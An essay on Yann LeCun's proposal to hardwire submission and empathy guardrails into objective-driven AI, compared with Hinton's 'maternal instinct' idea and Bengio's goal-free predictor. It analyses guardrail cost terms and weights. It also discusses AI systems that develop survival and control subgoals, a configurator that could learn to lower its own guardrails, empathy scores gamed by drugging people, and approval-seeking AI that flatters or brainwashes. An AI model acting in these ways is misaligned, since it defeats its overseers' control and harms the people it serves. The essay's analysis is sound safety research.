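# Yann LeCun's proposal to hardwire submission and empathy into AI

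## What Hinton and LeCun said in August 2025, and whether it was the same thing

Objective-driven AI is Yann LeCun's name for AI that would predict the results of its possible actions and choose those that best meet the goals people give it, within built-in limits he calls guardrails. In August 2025 he put submission to humans and empathy ahead of all other guardrails. He was replying to Geoffrey Hinton, who had just told a conference in Las Vegas that people will survive machines more intelligent than they are only if those machines have something like a mother's instincts. LeCun thought Hinton had arrived at a simpler form of his own idea, which was partly right.

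Hinton is an emeritus professor at the University of Toronto who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks. He left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. LeCun was chief AI scientist at Meta when he wrote his reply, and now chairs his own company, AMI Labs. He and Hinton shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yoshua Bengio. LeCun is the only one of the three who is not deeply worried about where AI is going (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). Hinton has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20 percent. Since they disagree so much about the danger, it would be a little surprising if they had the same remedy for it.

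### Hinton's talk in Las Vegas

At Ai4, an industry conference, on 12 August 2025, Hinton rejected a view he ascribed to "tech bros", that people must stay stronger than their AI systems by being dominant and keeping the systems submissive. "That's not going to work," he said, according to Egan's report *The 'godfather of AI' reveals the only way humanity can survive*, which CNN distributed. He said the systems will be much smarter than people and will find ways around whatever is meant to restrain them. He thought they might one day manage humans as easily as an adult bribes a three-year-old with candy.

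Hinton based this on the claim that any smart AI agent will quickly develop two subgoals, staying alive and getting more control (Rogelberg, 2025, *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies should imbue AI models*). Nobody has to program these in, because they help the agent with whatever else it is trying to do. A system that has been switched off cannot finish its task, and a system with more control can finish more tasks. The general thesis is called instrumental convergence. If Hinton is right, keeping AI submissive means permanently controlling a system that is more intelligent than we are and always has a reason to resist.

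Hinton knows of only one case in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one, that of a baby and its mother. The baby cannot force or persuade her, but she responds when it cries because evolution has given her instincts that make the crying hard to bear and because the people around her expect her to. Hinton wants the builders of AI to aim for the same relation, in which "They will be the mothers, and we will be the babies" (Fortune, 2025). "We need AI mothers rather than AI assistants," he said, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *'They're going to be much smarter than us'*, and he asked developers to think about "the rest of what's in a being" as well as its intelligence.

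Hinton also argued that the care would last. An AI that can rewrite its own code could in principle delete any instinct its makers had given it, but he said that one which really cared about people would not choose to. Most such AIs, he said, "won't want to get rid of the maternal instinct", because losing it could mean that people die. Much of the proposal rests on this argument, which is worrying because "most" allows for exceptions. He told the audience that he did not know how to put a maternal instinct into a machine, and that researchers had better start working on it.

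### LeCun's reply

LeCun answered on LinkedIn within days, writing that Hinton was "basically proposing a simplified version of what I've been saying for several years". His own proposal, he went on, was to hardwire the architecture of an AI system so that it can only take actions that work toward objectives people have given it, subject to guardrails. "Hardwired" here means that the designers set something and the system's own learning does not change it. *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are vital*, by midian182, quotes the post at some length.

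LeCun listed submission to humans first among the guardrails and empathy second, but defined neither. It is also unclear how important he considered them. midian182 reports that he treated both as imperative, while The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* gives them as examples among others. He did not think they were enough, because a safe system would also need many simple, low-level rules, such as not running people over, or not swinging an arm around when somebody is nearby, especially while holding a kitchen knife. These examples come from cars and household robots because LeCun was thinking about machines that move around among people, rather than chatbots.

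LeCun said the hardwired objectives would be the machine's equivalent of "instinct or drives in animals and humans". He noted that evolution has wired parental instincts into animals, which lead them to care for their young, protect them and sometimes defer to them. As a side effect, humans and many other species also protect, befriend and nurture helpless or cute creatures of other species, including some they might otherwise eat.

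That side effect supports Hinton's case, perhaps more than LeCun intended. One obvious objection to an AI mother is that humans are not her children. Maternal care evolved because it helped a mother's own offspring survive, and a machine has no offspring and shares no genes with anybody. LeCun's remark provides an answer, since a drive that evolved for one's own young plainly can attach to something else. But it attaches erratically, as when people bottle-feed orphaned lambs but also eat lamb. Helplessness and a certain kind of face trigger the feeling. If a machine's concern for humans depended on similar triggers, it would care about anything that had those features, so a designer would want to direct its care at humans deliberately.

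Press accounts conflated the two men's statements. In the headline on midian182's story, both men warn that maternal instincts are vital, but the phrase is Hinton's. Hinton also said on CNN that without such instincts "we're going to be history". In his quoted sentences, LeCun discusses objectives and guardrails and makes no predictions.

### What LeCun had been saying for several years

LeCun's claim to priority holds up. In 2019 he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a Scientific American essay, that intelligence does not bring with it a wish to dominate. They wrote that humans have that wish because they descend from social animals that had to compete to survive. Since machines lack that ancestry, they argued, a machine will not want to dominate unless somebody builds the wish in.

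LeCun had also raised the idea of hardwiring in 2019. In the *Yann LeCun* episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, he said that people live under rules they have to follow, and that designers could "hardwire this into our machines". He added that he did not advocate Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, the fictional code that forbids a robot to harm a human and requires it to obey one, because he did not think them practical. He also thought the question premature, since nobody had autonomous intelligent machines to apply it to. His disclaimer about Asimov reads oddly now because empathy and submission are close to the first two laws, though LeCun means them as drives that shape every choice rather than as commands.

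In his 2022 paper on autonomous machine intelligence, LeCun listed basic drives that a designer could hardwire. One was feeling good "when perceiving joy in nearby humans to motivate empathy"; others included hunger, curiosity and a legged robot's urge to stand up. The critical essay *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* quotes the passage on empathy.

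LeCun has a longer record of comments on submission. In *Meta's Head of AI Has Some Interesting Beliefs About Dominance and Submission*, Harrison Dupré collected LeCun's Twitter posts from his time at Meta claiming that evolution had hardwired people for dominance or submission. LeCun wrote that most people "have no problem leading groups of people who are smarter than themselves", and gave the example of political, business and military leaders with their staffs and advisers. He applied the same image to AI in a January 2024 lecture at the University of Washington, where LeCun (2024) wrote on a slide that having AI assistants would be like having "a staff of smart 'people' working for us". Two months later, in the slides for a talk at Harvard, LeCun (2024) called for systems that are controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". Fine-tuning is extra training that adjusts how a finished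 model behaves.

### Is Hinton's idea a simplified version of LeCun's?

Hinton and LeCun agree on a good deal. In a forum discussion, *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, LeCun is quoted as saying that machines will "eventually surpass human intelligence in all domains where humans are intelligent". In a talk summarised in Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, he hoped for human-level AI within five to ten years. Both men want safety to come from something inside the machine, rather than from rules and restraints added once it is finished. Both also take evolution as proof that this is possible, since it has produced creatures whose built-in drives make them look after the weak.

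LeCun's claim can be taken further. In Las Vegas, Hinton attacked submission that humans maintain by being stronger. LeCun's submission is a drive built into the system itself, so humans don't have to enforce it. Hinton himself described the mother as "controlled" by the baby, and LeCun's post lists deference to offspring among the things that parental instinct produces. On this reading, Hinton rejected only a cruder form of submission than the one LeCun proposes. LeCun's design with empathy as its only guardrail looks a lot like an AI mother, so "simplified" would be a fair description of Hinton's proposal.

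The baby in Hinton's analogy controls very little. It can get itself fed and picked up, but it has no say over where the family lives, and if it reaches for the kitchen knife its mother takes the knife away. Hinton acknowledges this. BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI* reports that at a conference in Toronto in 2026 he showed a slide on which the AI wants humans "to be happy and to realize their full but rather limited potential". LeCun's machines are more like staff, with a person setting the objective and cleverer subordinates carrying it out. Where a human and the machine disagree about what is good for the human, Hinton's machine would presumably follow its own judgement, and LeCun's, if submission comes first, would follow the human's. Hinton left submission out because he thinks it will fail, not to simplify the proposal.

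The staff comparison also contradicts the premise of Hinton's talk. He said the mother and baby are the only model available of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. LeCun had already given another, that of presidents and generals, who direct people smarter than themselves every day. But an adviser may be somewhat smarter than a minister, while Hinton is talking about a gap like the one between an adult and a toddler. The minister can also dismiss the adviser, has the law on his side and controls the adviser's pay, and Hinton expects people to lose those advantages. Hinton's own example has a different weakness, because nobody engineered mothers' instincts.

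The two men also want built-in drives for different reasons. Hinton expects any capable agent to develop a drive toward survival and control, and he wants care built in as a counterweight. LeCun, going by the 2019 essay, expects no such drive, so his submission drive would have nothing to counteract. The essay does not fully answer Hinton's point, though, because it explains only why a machine would not inherit a lust for power. In Hinton's account, an agent would seek survival and control as subgoals without inheriting them, as long as it had a task and enough intelligence to see that being switched off would get in the way.

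The two men therefore rely on different things to keep the drive in place. Hinton relies on the machine's motives, since the mother in his analogy could drop her instinct but does not want to. LeCun relies on engineering to build an architecture that leaves the machine no way to act outside its guardrails, and one approach could work while the other fails.

Hinton named the result he wanted, but said he had no method for achieving it. LeCun has a design, in which the machine checks predicted outcomes against its guardrails before it acts, but it needs a different kind of AI from the one most people use. French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* reports that he said at the VivaTech fair that large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, are "simply not a path to human-level intelligence". Hinton's maternal instinct is not tied to any architecture, and BetaKit describes him as wanting companies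 to train it in, which would not make it hardwired in LeCun's sense.

Two other speakers at Ai4 disagreed with Hinton, and their objections offer a rough test of whether his proposal is the same as LeCun's. Fei-Fei Li, who runs the startup World Labs, told CNN that the maternal model was "the wrong way to frame it". She wants AI that preserves human dignity and agency, which she thinks nobody should be asked to give up. This is a serious objection to Hinton's proposal, which puts humans in the position of the baby, but it barely applies to LeCun's, which keeps them in charge. Emmett Shear's objection applies to both. Shear, who heads the alignment startup Softmax and was briefly OpenAI's interim chief executive, would rather build collaborative relationships between people and AI than try to instil human values in it.

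### Since then

Hinton does not seem to have answered LeCun in public, but he has kept repeating the part of his argument that LeCun's reply passed over. In Toronto he again told technology leaders to stop trying to make superintelligent AI submit and serve as an executive assistant. He went further than he had in Las Vegas, saying "We need to make them care more about us than they do about themselves." He added that only AIs of this kind could protect people from rogue ones, and called the idea "the best I can do here, so far". He again called for giving AI maternal instincts at the Sana AI Summit in New York in late May 2026, according to TechNews' *AI 是新實體還是預測工具* (2026).

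On 20 October 2026 Hinton brought the proposal to Starmus, a science festival in Tenerife. The Spanish news agency EFE covered the talk, and both ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026) and Magdaleno (2026), in *KI als Mutter*, open with the same contrast between an obedient assistant and a mother with a helpless baby. Hinton's position on self-modification may have shifted. In Las Vegas he said that a caring AI would not want to stop caring. In Tenerife, according to the summary of EFE's report in EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* (2026), he asked whether developers could build a protective disposition that would survive in a system able to change its own code.

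LeCun spent that October arguing that there was not much to worry about. He told Forlini that he had "zero concerns" about a recent string of incidents in which AI agents had gone astray, including the July 2026 hack of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, by OpenAI's agents. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he said, and he blamed leaky, badly designed sandboxes, the closed environments in which companies test such systems. In his own terms, he was describing machines with a task objective but no guardrail. In Seoul on 12 October, he called an AI takeover science fiction and said that, with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building a jet aircraft. *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026) reports that he also noted that companies can fine-tune language models to keep them from giving dangerous answers. That seems to conflict with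 the Harvard slide, which advised against fine-tuning. Perhaps he meant only current models, which he does not think are clever enough to control anyone. The machines he wants to build in their place still need guardrails as part of their design.

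## How the guardrails would work inside objective-driven AI

In LeCun's design, the machine scores each plan by its predicted results, and guardrails are the parts of the score that make dangerous plans score badly. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) sets out the modules such a machine would need. LeCun called it a position paper and wrote that almost all of its ideas came from other people. Parts of the design are still unspecified, and he said in a later WIRED interview, reposted by AIPressRoom, that nobody could yet demonstrate the architecture.

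### The planning loop

Suppose somebody asks a kitchen robot to take a knife to the chopping board on the far side of the room. The robot would go through these steps:

1. The perception module turns the readings from cameras and other sensors into an estimate of the current state of the world, written s[0]. It covers where the knife and the board are and who is standing nearby.
2. The actor, which is the module that comes up with plans, proposes a sequence of actions.
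3. The world model predicts the state that would follow the first action, s[1], then uses that to predict s[2], and so on to the end of the plan.
4. The cost module gives every predicted state a number, low for good and high for bad, and adds the numbers up.
5. The actor changes the plan to lower the total, and the machine goes round steps 2 to 5 until it finds nothing much better.
6. The robot carries out the first action, or the first few, then looks at the world again and starts over.

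LeCun wants every module to be differentiable, so that the actor can calculate how a slight change to an action would affect the total cost. It can then adjust the whole plan in small steps that lower the cost. This works for smooth quantities such as the angle of an arm. For a choice like going left or right round the table, the actor may need a slower search that tries the options one by one.

Engineers call this loop model-predictive control, and LeCun traces it to work on optimal control in the 1950s. Chemical plants already use it, which supports his case by showing that planning by prediction can work. But an engineer at a chemical plant usually has a model of a few well-understood quantities, while LeCun's robot would have to learn a world model that includes people, largely from observation. The paper also gives the machine a faster, reactive mode that skips both the planning and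 the scoring.

### What goes into the score

LeCun writes the cost of a state s as

C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

IC is the intrinsic cost, the hardwired module that holds the machine's basic drives. TC is the trainable cost, or critic, which learns to predict what the intrinsic cost will be later on. The intrinsic cost is itself a weighted sum:

IC(s) = Σ uᵢ ICᵢ(s)

Each ICᵢ is one drive, such as avoiding damage or keeping the battery charged. The number uᵢ is the weight on that drive, and Σ means adding up over all of them. The critic has the same form, with its own terms and weights. For a plan of T steps, the machine then adds up the cost of every state it predicts:

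total cost = Σ C(s[t]), for t from 1 to T

Simulation takes a lot of computation and has to stop somewhere, so the critic estimates the intrinsic cost beyond that point. A robot that simulates ten seconds ahead, for example, can use the critic to estimate the cost after that. The critic learns from memory by taking a past state, predicting the intrinsic cost that followed some time later, and adjusting to reduce the squared difference between its prediction and the recorded cost. Past the end of the simulation, any guardrail in the intrinsic cost therefore affects planning only through this learned estimate.

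The intrinsic cost does not learn. LeCun wrote that it must be "immutable and not subject to learning (nor to external modifications)", to keep the machine from drifting toward bad behaviour. The 2022 paper puts hardwired empathy in the intrinsic cost but does not include submission. *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024), a set of Harvard slides, says that objective-driven systems "will be made subservient to humans" but shows no term for submission. It would presumably be another ICᵢ, in the same sum as the robot's battery level, its curiosity and a drive to have some effect on the world, even though it is supposed to take priority over them.

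Some of the submission comes from the system's design rather than from any term in its objective. A person supplies the goal, and the machine searches for a way to reach it. Because the machine cannot pick its own goal, it is obedient in one sense even without guardrails.

### Task objectives and guardrail objectives

The Harvard slides distinguish the parts of the score more clearly than the paper does. A task objective measures how far the predicted outcome is from the goal. Guardrail objectives are "immutable objective terms that ensure safety". The machine searches for actions that minimise both.

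In the slides, the task cost applies to the final state and the guardrail costs to every state along the way. A kitchen robot that knocks somebody over on its way to the chopping board still ends up at the board with the knife, so scoring only the final state might miss the fall.

Long plans have to be broken into levels. LeCun's example is a trip from his office at New York University to Paris. At the top level, the machine minimises the distance to Paris by planning to get to the airport and catch a plane. The level below then minimises the distance to the airport by planning to go down to the street and take a taxi, and so on down to the movement of individual muscles. Higher levels plan further ahead but in less detail. LeCun puts guardrails at every level, which is necessary because no single level has enough information to detect every danger. The top-level plan doesn't include details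 such as a taxi door closing on someone's fingers, while the bottom level predicts only a second or two ahead, which is too short to show that the trip will leave a child alone overnight.

Hierarchical planning would make empathy harder to hardwire, because each level describes the world in its own abstract terms and would need a guardrail that fits them. The 2022 paper calls hierarchical planning "a largely unsolved problem", and two years later the slides listed training on toy planning problems as work in progress.

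### A price or a prohibition

The numbers in this example are invented. The robot is holding the knife, and a person is standing between it and the board. It can swing its arm straight past the person, or wait and go round. The fast plan has a task cost of 1 and a guardrail cost of 5. The slow plan has a task cost of 4, because it takes longer, and a guardrail cost of 0. Each plan's total cost is its task cost plus its guardrail cost times the guardrail's weight.

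| Guardrail | Fast plan | Slow plan | The robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight 1 | 1 + 5 = 6 | 4 + 0 = 4 | Slow |
| Weight 0.5 | 1 + 2.5 = 3.5 | 4 + 0 = 4 | Fast |
| Hard constraint | Not available | 4 | Slow |

In the first two rows, the guardrail is a penalty that the robot weighs against the task cost. The guardrail term always gives the fast plan a 5, but the robot's choice flips when the weight on that term crosses 0.6. The choice can also flip without a change in weight. If the person is in a hurry and the slow plan's task cost rises to 7, the fast plan wins at weight 1, with a total cost of 6 against 7. Under a hard constraint, the hurry makes no difference because the robot rules out the fast plan without comparing costs.

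Making every guardrail a hard constraint would cause two problems. The first is that the system searches for a plan efficiently by following the cost downhill. A penalty can give it a slope to follow, but a prohibition makes the cost jump suddenly, and the paper warns that such jumps may rule out this method. The second is that a robot holding a knife in a room with people can never predict a zero chance of harm. A rule that forbids any risk would leave it with no plan, since even standing still with the knife may break the rule. The designer therefore has to choose a level of risk that is low enough.

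The answer also depends on how the machine handles uncertainty. In the slides, the machine can plan for the average case or the worst case. Suppose the 5 in the example represents a 1 percent chance of cutting the person, with a cut scored at 500. If the robot plans for the average case, it counts the penalty as 5, and at weight 0.5 it swings its arm. If it plans for the worst case, it counts the full 500. At the same weight, the fast plan then scores 251 against the slower plan's 4, so the robot rejects it. Worst-case planning makes a penalty behave much more like a prohibition, but almost any action has a bad worst case, so the robot could become too cautious to be useful.

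Submission and empathy probably need different treatment. For submission, a rule such as "never carry on with a plan after a person has said stop" makes sense as a hard constraint. Empathy is a matter of degree, so it fits better as a penalty for causing pain. An absolute ban would stop a robot from taking out a splinter, while a penalty would let it weigh a little pain now against more later.

### Who sets the weights

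In the 2022 paper, the machine sets the weights itself. The configurator, the module that prepares all the others for a task, chooses each uᵢ so that the machine can concentrate on different things at different times. The drives are immutable, but the configurator can change how much each one counts. If a designer hardwired a drive against swinging knives near people, for example, the configurator could multiply it by 0.5.

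There is a good reason to let the configurator adjust the strength of built-in drives. One of LeCun's examples of a built-in discomfort is "wielding dangerous tools". A robot with that drive at full strength would never chop an onion, so something has to turn the drive down for cooking and up again when a toddler walks in. In this design, the configurator has to judge what each situation requires. LeCun calls it the "most mysterious" part of his proposal and leaves open how it would learn to break a task into subgoals.

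LeCun warned that "complex modulation" of the intrinsic cost could make the machine's drives hard to control, including the terms that implement safety guardrails. So he suggested that the configurator only adjust the weights in a simple sum, and kept the more flexible methods for the critic. But changing a weight is enough to let the machine move the knife past somebody's face. The obvious fix is to stop the configurator from changing the guardrails' weights, or at least to set a minimum for them. The Harvard slides may mean this by calling guardrails immutable, but they keep the configurator and do not mention the weights.

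LeCun uses the phrase "safe by construction" in the slides. If the guardrails are penalties with adjustable weights, the design guarantees only that danger will have some effect on the machine's choices. For the phrase to be true, a guardrail has to be a hard constraint, or a penalty with a fixed weight so large that no gain on the task could outweigh it. Even then, the guarantee covers only the outcomes the machine predicts, which may differ from what actually happens.

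LeCun has described the guardrails both as penalties and as constraints. In a 2019 debate that Parlons Futur reproduces, he said it would be stupid to give a superintelligent machine open-ended objectives without "some safeguard terms in the objective", which describes a penalty. By 2026 he was writing about constraints that the system must obey. His safety claim depends on the guardrails being constraints, but the equations he has published are closer to penalties.

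### The case against fine-tuning a language model

Companies already train language models to refuse dangerous requests. LeCun considers this inadequate, mainly because a language model has no step for scoring the consequences of what it is about to do. It produces its output one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Fine-tuning changes which tokens are likely, which makes the model tend to refuse dangerous requests but does not add a separate guardrail.

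Such a tendency is only reliable near the examples that produced it. *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), an interview in the journal *Daedalus*, discusses the problem as one of cost. Experts can write model answers for common questions, LeCun says, but "there's always a long tail of other questions and prompts" that the training missed, and there a system that seemed brilliant can suddenly look stupid. He is talking about competence, but the argument also applies to safety, where the strange prompt may come from somebody looking for a gap. A guardrail objective, by contrast, applies to every plan the machine considers, including plans for situations that nobody foresaw. This is the best argument for his design, although the world model that feeds the guardrail is also trained and must have its own long tail of situations that its training missed.

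His more famous argument is weaker. Suppose each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. The chance that an answer of n tokens is still correct is then

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

which shrinks toward zero as the answer grows. With an error rate of one in a thousand, a figure chosen for illustration, an answer of 1,000 tokens has a 37 percent chance of being correct and one of 5,000 tokens has less than 1 percent. The Harvard slides conclude that this is "not fixable" without a major redesign.

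LeCun's slide allows for a whole set of correct answers, so the software firm Lokad is not quite fair when it objects on its company blog that his argument assumes only one. The bigger problem is that his formula makes every error permanent. A model that notices a mistake on line 40 and fixes it on line 60 is back among the correct answers, but the formula doesn't allow for that. If it described today's systems, they would be hopeless at long tasks. Yet in the abstract for his 2026 conference talk, *Avoiding Uncontrolled Agency with the Scientist AI*, Bengio describes the abilities of AI agents as "rising exponentially" and gives progress in reasoning as one of the causes. LeCun offered a partial answer when he told Manyika that systems which generate many candidate answers and use a second network to pick the best are "no longer pure LLMs". He may be right, but then the formula applies to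 a kind of system that the leading companies have moved beyond.

LeCun has since put more weight on prediction. In April 2026, he told an audience at Brown University that almost none of the current agentic systems can predict the outcome of their actions, which "might be dangerous" (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026). This seems too strong as a claim about ability, since a language model can often describe what a command would do if somebody asks. It holds up better as a claim about design, because nothing in a plain language model forces the choice of command to depend on that description. LeCun's loop predicts outcomes first and chooses an action based on those predictions.

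### The disagreement with Bengio

Yoshua Bengio, LeCun's fellow laureate, also thinks current language models are unsafe, but he draws nearly the opposite conclusion. According to LeCun, Bengio said at the AI Impact Summit in Delhi in February 2026 that AI systems should make predictions without having any goal, like an idealised scientist, because goals could give them dangerous drives.

LeCun replied in a post that the blog entry *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* reproduces. "I completely disagree with the whole premise," he wrote. He thought no system could do anything useful without an objective. In his view, language models are unsafe because they have no objectives and "merely emulate the humans who produced the text". He repeated the remedy from his reply to Hinton in stronger words, saying that by construction an AI system "must" fulfil the goal people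 give it and "must" abide by the guardrails.

When LeCun says that language models have no objectives, he means that they have no explicit goal to check their plans against while they are running. Training does give them an objective, which is to predict the next token, and fine-tuning adds others.

Bengio does not seem to have answered the post directly, but his work makes clear that he worries more about hidden goals than explicit ones. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio and Ghosn (2026) warn of "implicit agency", or "goal-directed behavior that designers never specified". They argue that it can arise when training rewards a system for the consequences of its outputs. In January 2026 Bengio told Fortune (2026) that he was "very confident" it was possible to build AI without hidden goals. In an overview from LawZero, Bengio's research organisation, Fornasiere,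 Richardson and colleagues (2026) divide agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and the means to act, and propose to build up the first while limiting the other two. LeCun, by contrast, is defending explicit objectives and guardrails that people can inspect.

His worry does apply to LeCun's machine, but to some parts more than others. The world model is fairly safe because, like the predictor Bengio wants, it learns by predicting what happens and is not rewarded for bringing anything about. The configurator is less safe. LeCun does not say how to train it, and the natural way would be to reward it when the machine completes its tasks. Low guardrail weights help to complete tasks, as the knife example shows, so this training could teach the configurator to turn the guardrails down. The machine would then have a goal that no designer gave it, even though every hardwired term was still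 in place.

LeCun's objection that a system without goals is useless has some merit, and Bengio partly concedes it. He told the podcaster Robert Wiblin that the world is demanding and building agents with goals. In the short term, Bengio plans to use a predictor as a guardrail on other people's agents. It would estimate the probability that a proposed action will cause harm and block the action if that probability is too high. LeCun's machines would need the same kind of hard constraint on predicted outcomes to be safe by construction. Bengio would keep the predictor separate from the agent it checks, while LeCun would have one machine both search for plans and judge them.

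## Can submission and empathy be written down as objectives?

Some guardrails are easy to write down. If a robot's arm has a force sensor, an engineer can write a penalty in about one line of code that is zero below a safe limit and climbs steeply above it. Many of the drives LeCun suggested for robots in 2022 are of this kind, such as avoiding excessive force, dangerous heat and a flat battery. "Don't run people over" is harder because the machine has to recognise a person, but everybody can agree afterwards on whether it ran somebody over, so the designers can test the guardrail and correct it.

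Empathy and submission depend on what people feel and want, which no sensor measures. The designer has to use something observable instead, such as a smile as a sign of happiness or a spoken order as a sign of what somebody wants. But people sometimes smile when they are miserable and give orders they later regret.

### Scoring joy and pain

LeCun's 2022 paper describes empathy in a few phrases. The machine would find the joy, company and praise of nearby humans rewarding and their pain unpleasant. LeCun gave no formula and did not explain how the machine would detect joy. He argued that designing an objective is "considerably simpler to engineer" than programming a behaviour, because the machine works out how to meet the objective, even in conditions nobody expected. This is an advantage for a robot learning to walk, but with empathy most of the difficulty is in deciding what the objective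 should be.

One way around this, which LeCun mentions, is for a machine to watch expert teachers and infer the objective they seem to be pursuing. Perhaps it could learn kindness from kind people in the same way. But LeCun puts what the machine learns this way into the critic, which is trainable, so the empathy would no longer be hardwired.

Steven Byrnes, whose full-time job is working out how to give brain-like AI good motives, tried to fill in the missing detail in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, his 2023 critique. Suppose the designers record what a robot sees while it flails around, and pay people to rate each video frame from 1 to 10 on five questions:

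1. Is the robot interacting with humans?
2. Are the humans nearby feeling joy?
3. Is the robot in human company?
4. Is somebody praising it?
5. Is somebody in pain?

A weighted average turns the ratings into one score, with pain counting against the rest. Leaving out the division, which changes nothing here, it looks like this:

score = w₁q₁ + w₂q₂ + w₃q₃ + w₄q₄ − w₅q₅

Each q is a rating and each w is its weight. The designers train a neural network to predict the score for any frame, freeze the network so that it stops learning, and put it into the intrinsic cost, where a high score means a low cost.

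Byrnes then imagines an AI that straps people into beds and puts them on endless heroin drips. They become so delirious that they keep thanking the AI for leaving the drip on. The AI has their company, joy and praise, and nobody is in pain, so its score is about as high as it can go.

The example shows that a machine can do perfectly on this score while doing something almost nobody wants, but not that it would. Byrnes points out that he isn't trying to get hold of heroin either, however good it might feel. LeCun's machine has less protection, though, because it looks for the plan with the lowest predicted cost. Other guardrails might still rule this plan out, and submission would help if somebody objected before the first injection. So the example is strongest against a machine whose only guardrail is empathy.

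Byrnes also acknowledged that he was guessing at what LeCun meant. A defender could add a sixth question, such as whether the people had agreed to the treatment. I doubt this would be enough, because what is wrong with the heroin ward depends mostly on how the patients got there and what they would have chosen with a clear head, and a person rating one frame of video can't see either.

A commenter under the essay objected that LeCun's intrinsic cost would be computed from the machine's internal description of the world, which might already represent things like consent, rather than from video. Byrnes replied that this could make the labelling much harder, since people would have to rate lists of numbers they cannot interpret. He also noted that the world model keeps learning, so its internal descriptions keep changing, while the function that scores them has to stay fixed. LeCun's paper does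 not resolve this problem.

Another difficulty is that a score can only reflect what is detected. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes argues that a penalty for lying is the same as a penalty for getting caught lying, because it only applies when something detects the lie. LeCun has a partial answer, because his guardrails score predicted states of the world. If the world model represents a statement as false, a guardrail could penalise the lie even if no human would ever find out. But somebody still has to train the guardrail, and human raters can only mark down the lies and pain they notice.

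### Does the human brain show that it can be done?

The best argument on LeCun's side is that most people care about others, so some set of built-in drives in the human brain must be able to produce empathy. Byrnes often makes this argument himself, but he thinks it is far from conclusive. The drives may produce kindness only in someone who grows up with a human body, in a human community, at human speed. Also, nobody knows what the drives are in enough detail to write them as code.

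The philosopher Paul Thagard doubts that the argument applies to computers. According to TechCentral.ie's account of his critique of Hinton, he argues that maternal instincts depend on chemistry, physiology and neural mechanisms that computers lack, so a machine could only simulate caring. *Empathic Solutions to Artificial Intelligence Problems?* agrees and adds that real care also needs emotional beings who feel something for each other.

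Thagard may well be right about feelings, but LeCun's proposal does not obviously need them. His guardrail has to change which plan the machine picks, and a number can do that whether or not the machine feels anything. illuminem describes how hormones turn adults who avoid infants into adults who cannot resist caring for them. In LeCun's terms, that sounds like a large change in the weight on a drive, which a computer can copy easily. A computer can't easily copy the ability to recognise a baby's distress and know what would help, because nobody has worked out how biology specifies it.

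TechCentral.ie also warns that simulated caring guarantees nothing once incentives change. This is a fair objection to a chatbot that has learned to sound kind. In LeCun's design, caring would itself be one of the incentives, so the danger is that another term in the objective outweighs it.

### Adding more drives

*H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* (2023), a reply to Byrnes, proposes an "Altruism Controller" to deal with that danger. H-JEPA is the kind of world model LeCun favours. The controller would track how much social drives, and selfish ones such as power and resources, contribute to each plan. Saving energy would normally be the main consideration when a robot opens a cupboard, but the person would be when it plans somebody's day. If selfish drives dominated where they normally don't, the controller would make the machine plan again. The post also suggests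 extra critics that judge plans by the standards of ethics, psychology and other disciplines.

The controller might catch a robot that neglects a patient to charge its battery. It would not help with the heroin ward, because nearly all of that plan's appeal comes from the social drives and the controller would rate it as unusually altruistic. The extra critics could help if somebody knew how to build them. The post concedes that humans do not agree on ethics, but a commenter replied that disagreement was not the main problem, because he would have no idea what code to write even if only one opinionated person's views counted.

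Byrnes has since made some progress in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), which separates two drives that LeCun had listed side by side. Sympathy makes other people's pleasure rewarding. Approval makes it rewarding when they think well of you, and in humans it grows into pride, honesty and respect for social norms. Byrnes argues that sympathy alone leads back to the heroin drips, and that approval restrains it. Most people would not force a stranger into a life of drugged bliss, partly because they don't want to be the sort of person who does that.

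On this account, LeCun was right to include praise as well as joy. But Byrnes expects an AI that wants approval to flatter people if it wants them to be pleased with it now, and to brainwash them if it wants them to be pleased eventually. He hopes an AI could instead take pride in being honest, as some people do even when nobody is watching, but he has only a rough idea of how to make that happen.

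Byrnes also sets out what the code would need. The machine must have concepts that correspond to human emotions, labelled so that the programmers can find them. It must use those concepts when it thinks about people, and the resulting thoughts must trigger the drives. A detailed model of human emotions would help with the labelling, but Byrnes says nobody has one and he does not know how to get one soon. Somebody must then make sympathy strong enough to matter without overriding everything else. This describes the problem much better than a few phrases about joy and pain, and it makes hardwired empathy look further away. Byrnes writes that he expects his favourite plan to fail.

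### Submission to whom?

LeCun's phrase "submission to humans" does not specify which humans. A robot that obeyed everybody would open the front door for a burglar. The reply that proposed the Altruism Controller makes a similar point, that a totally subservient robot could be "downright dangerous" in the wrong hands. The designer therefore has to specify whether the robot answers to its owner, its user, its manufacturer or the government, and what it does when they disagree. As Bashir explains, Iason Gabriel, who writes on the ethics of AI, separates the technical challenge of aligning an AI with human values from the question of whose values to use. Submission raises a version of the second question, because even if the values are left to people, the designer still has to decide whose orders count.

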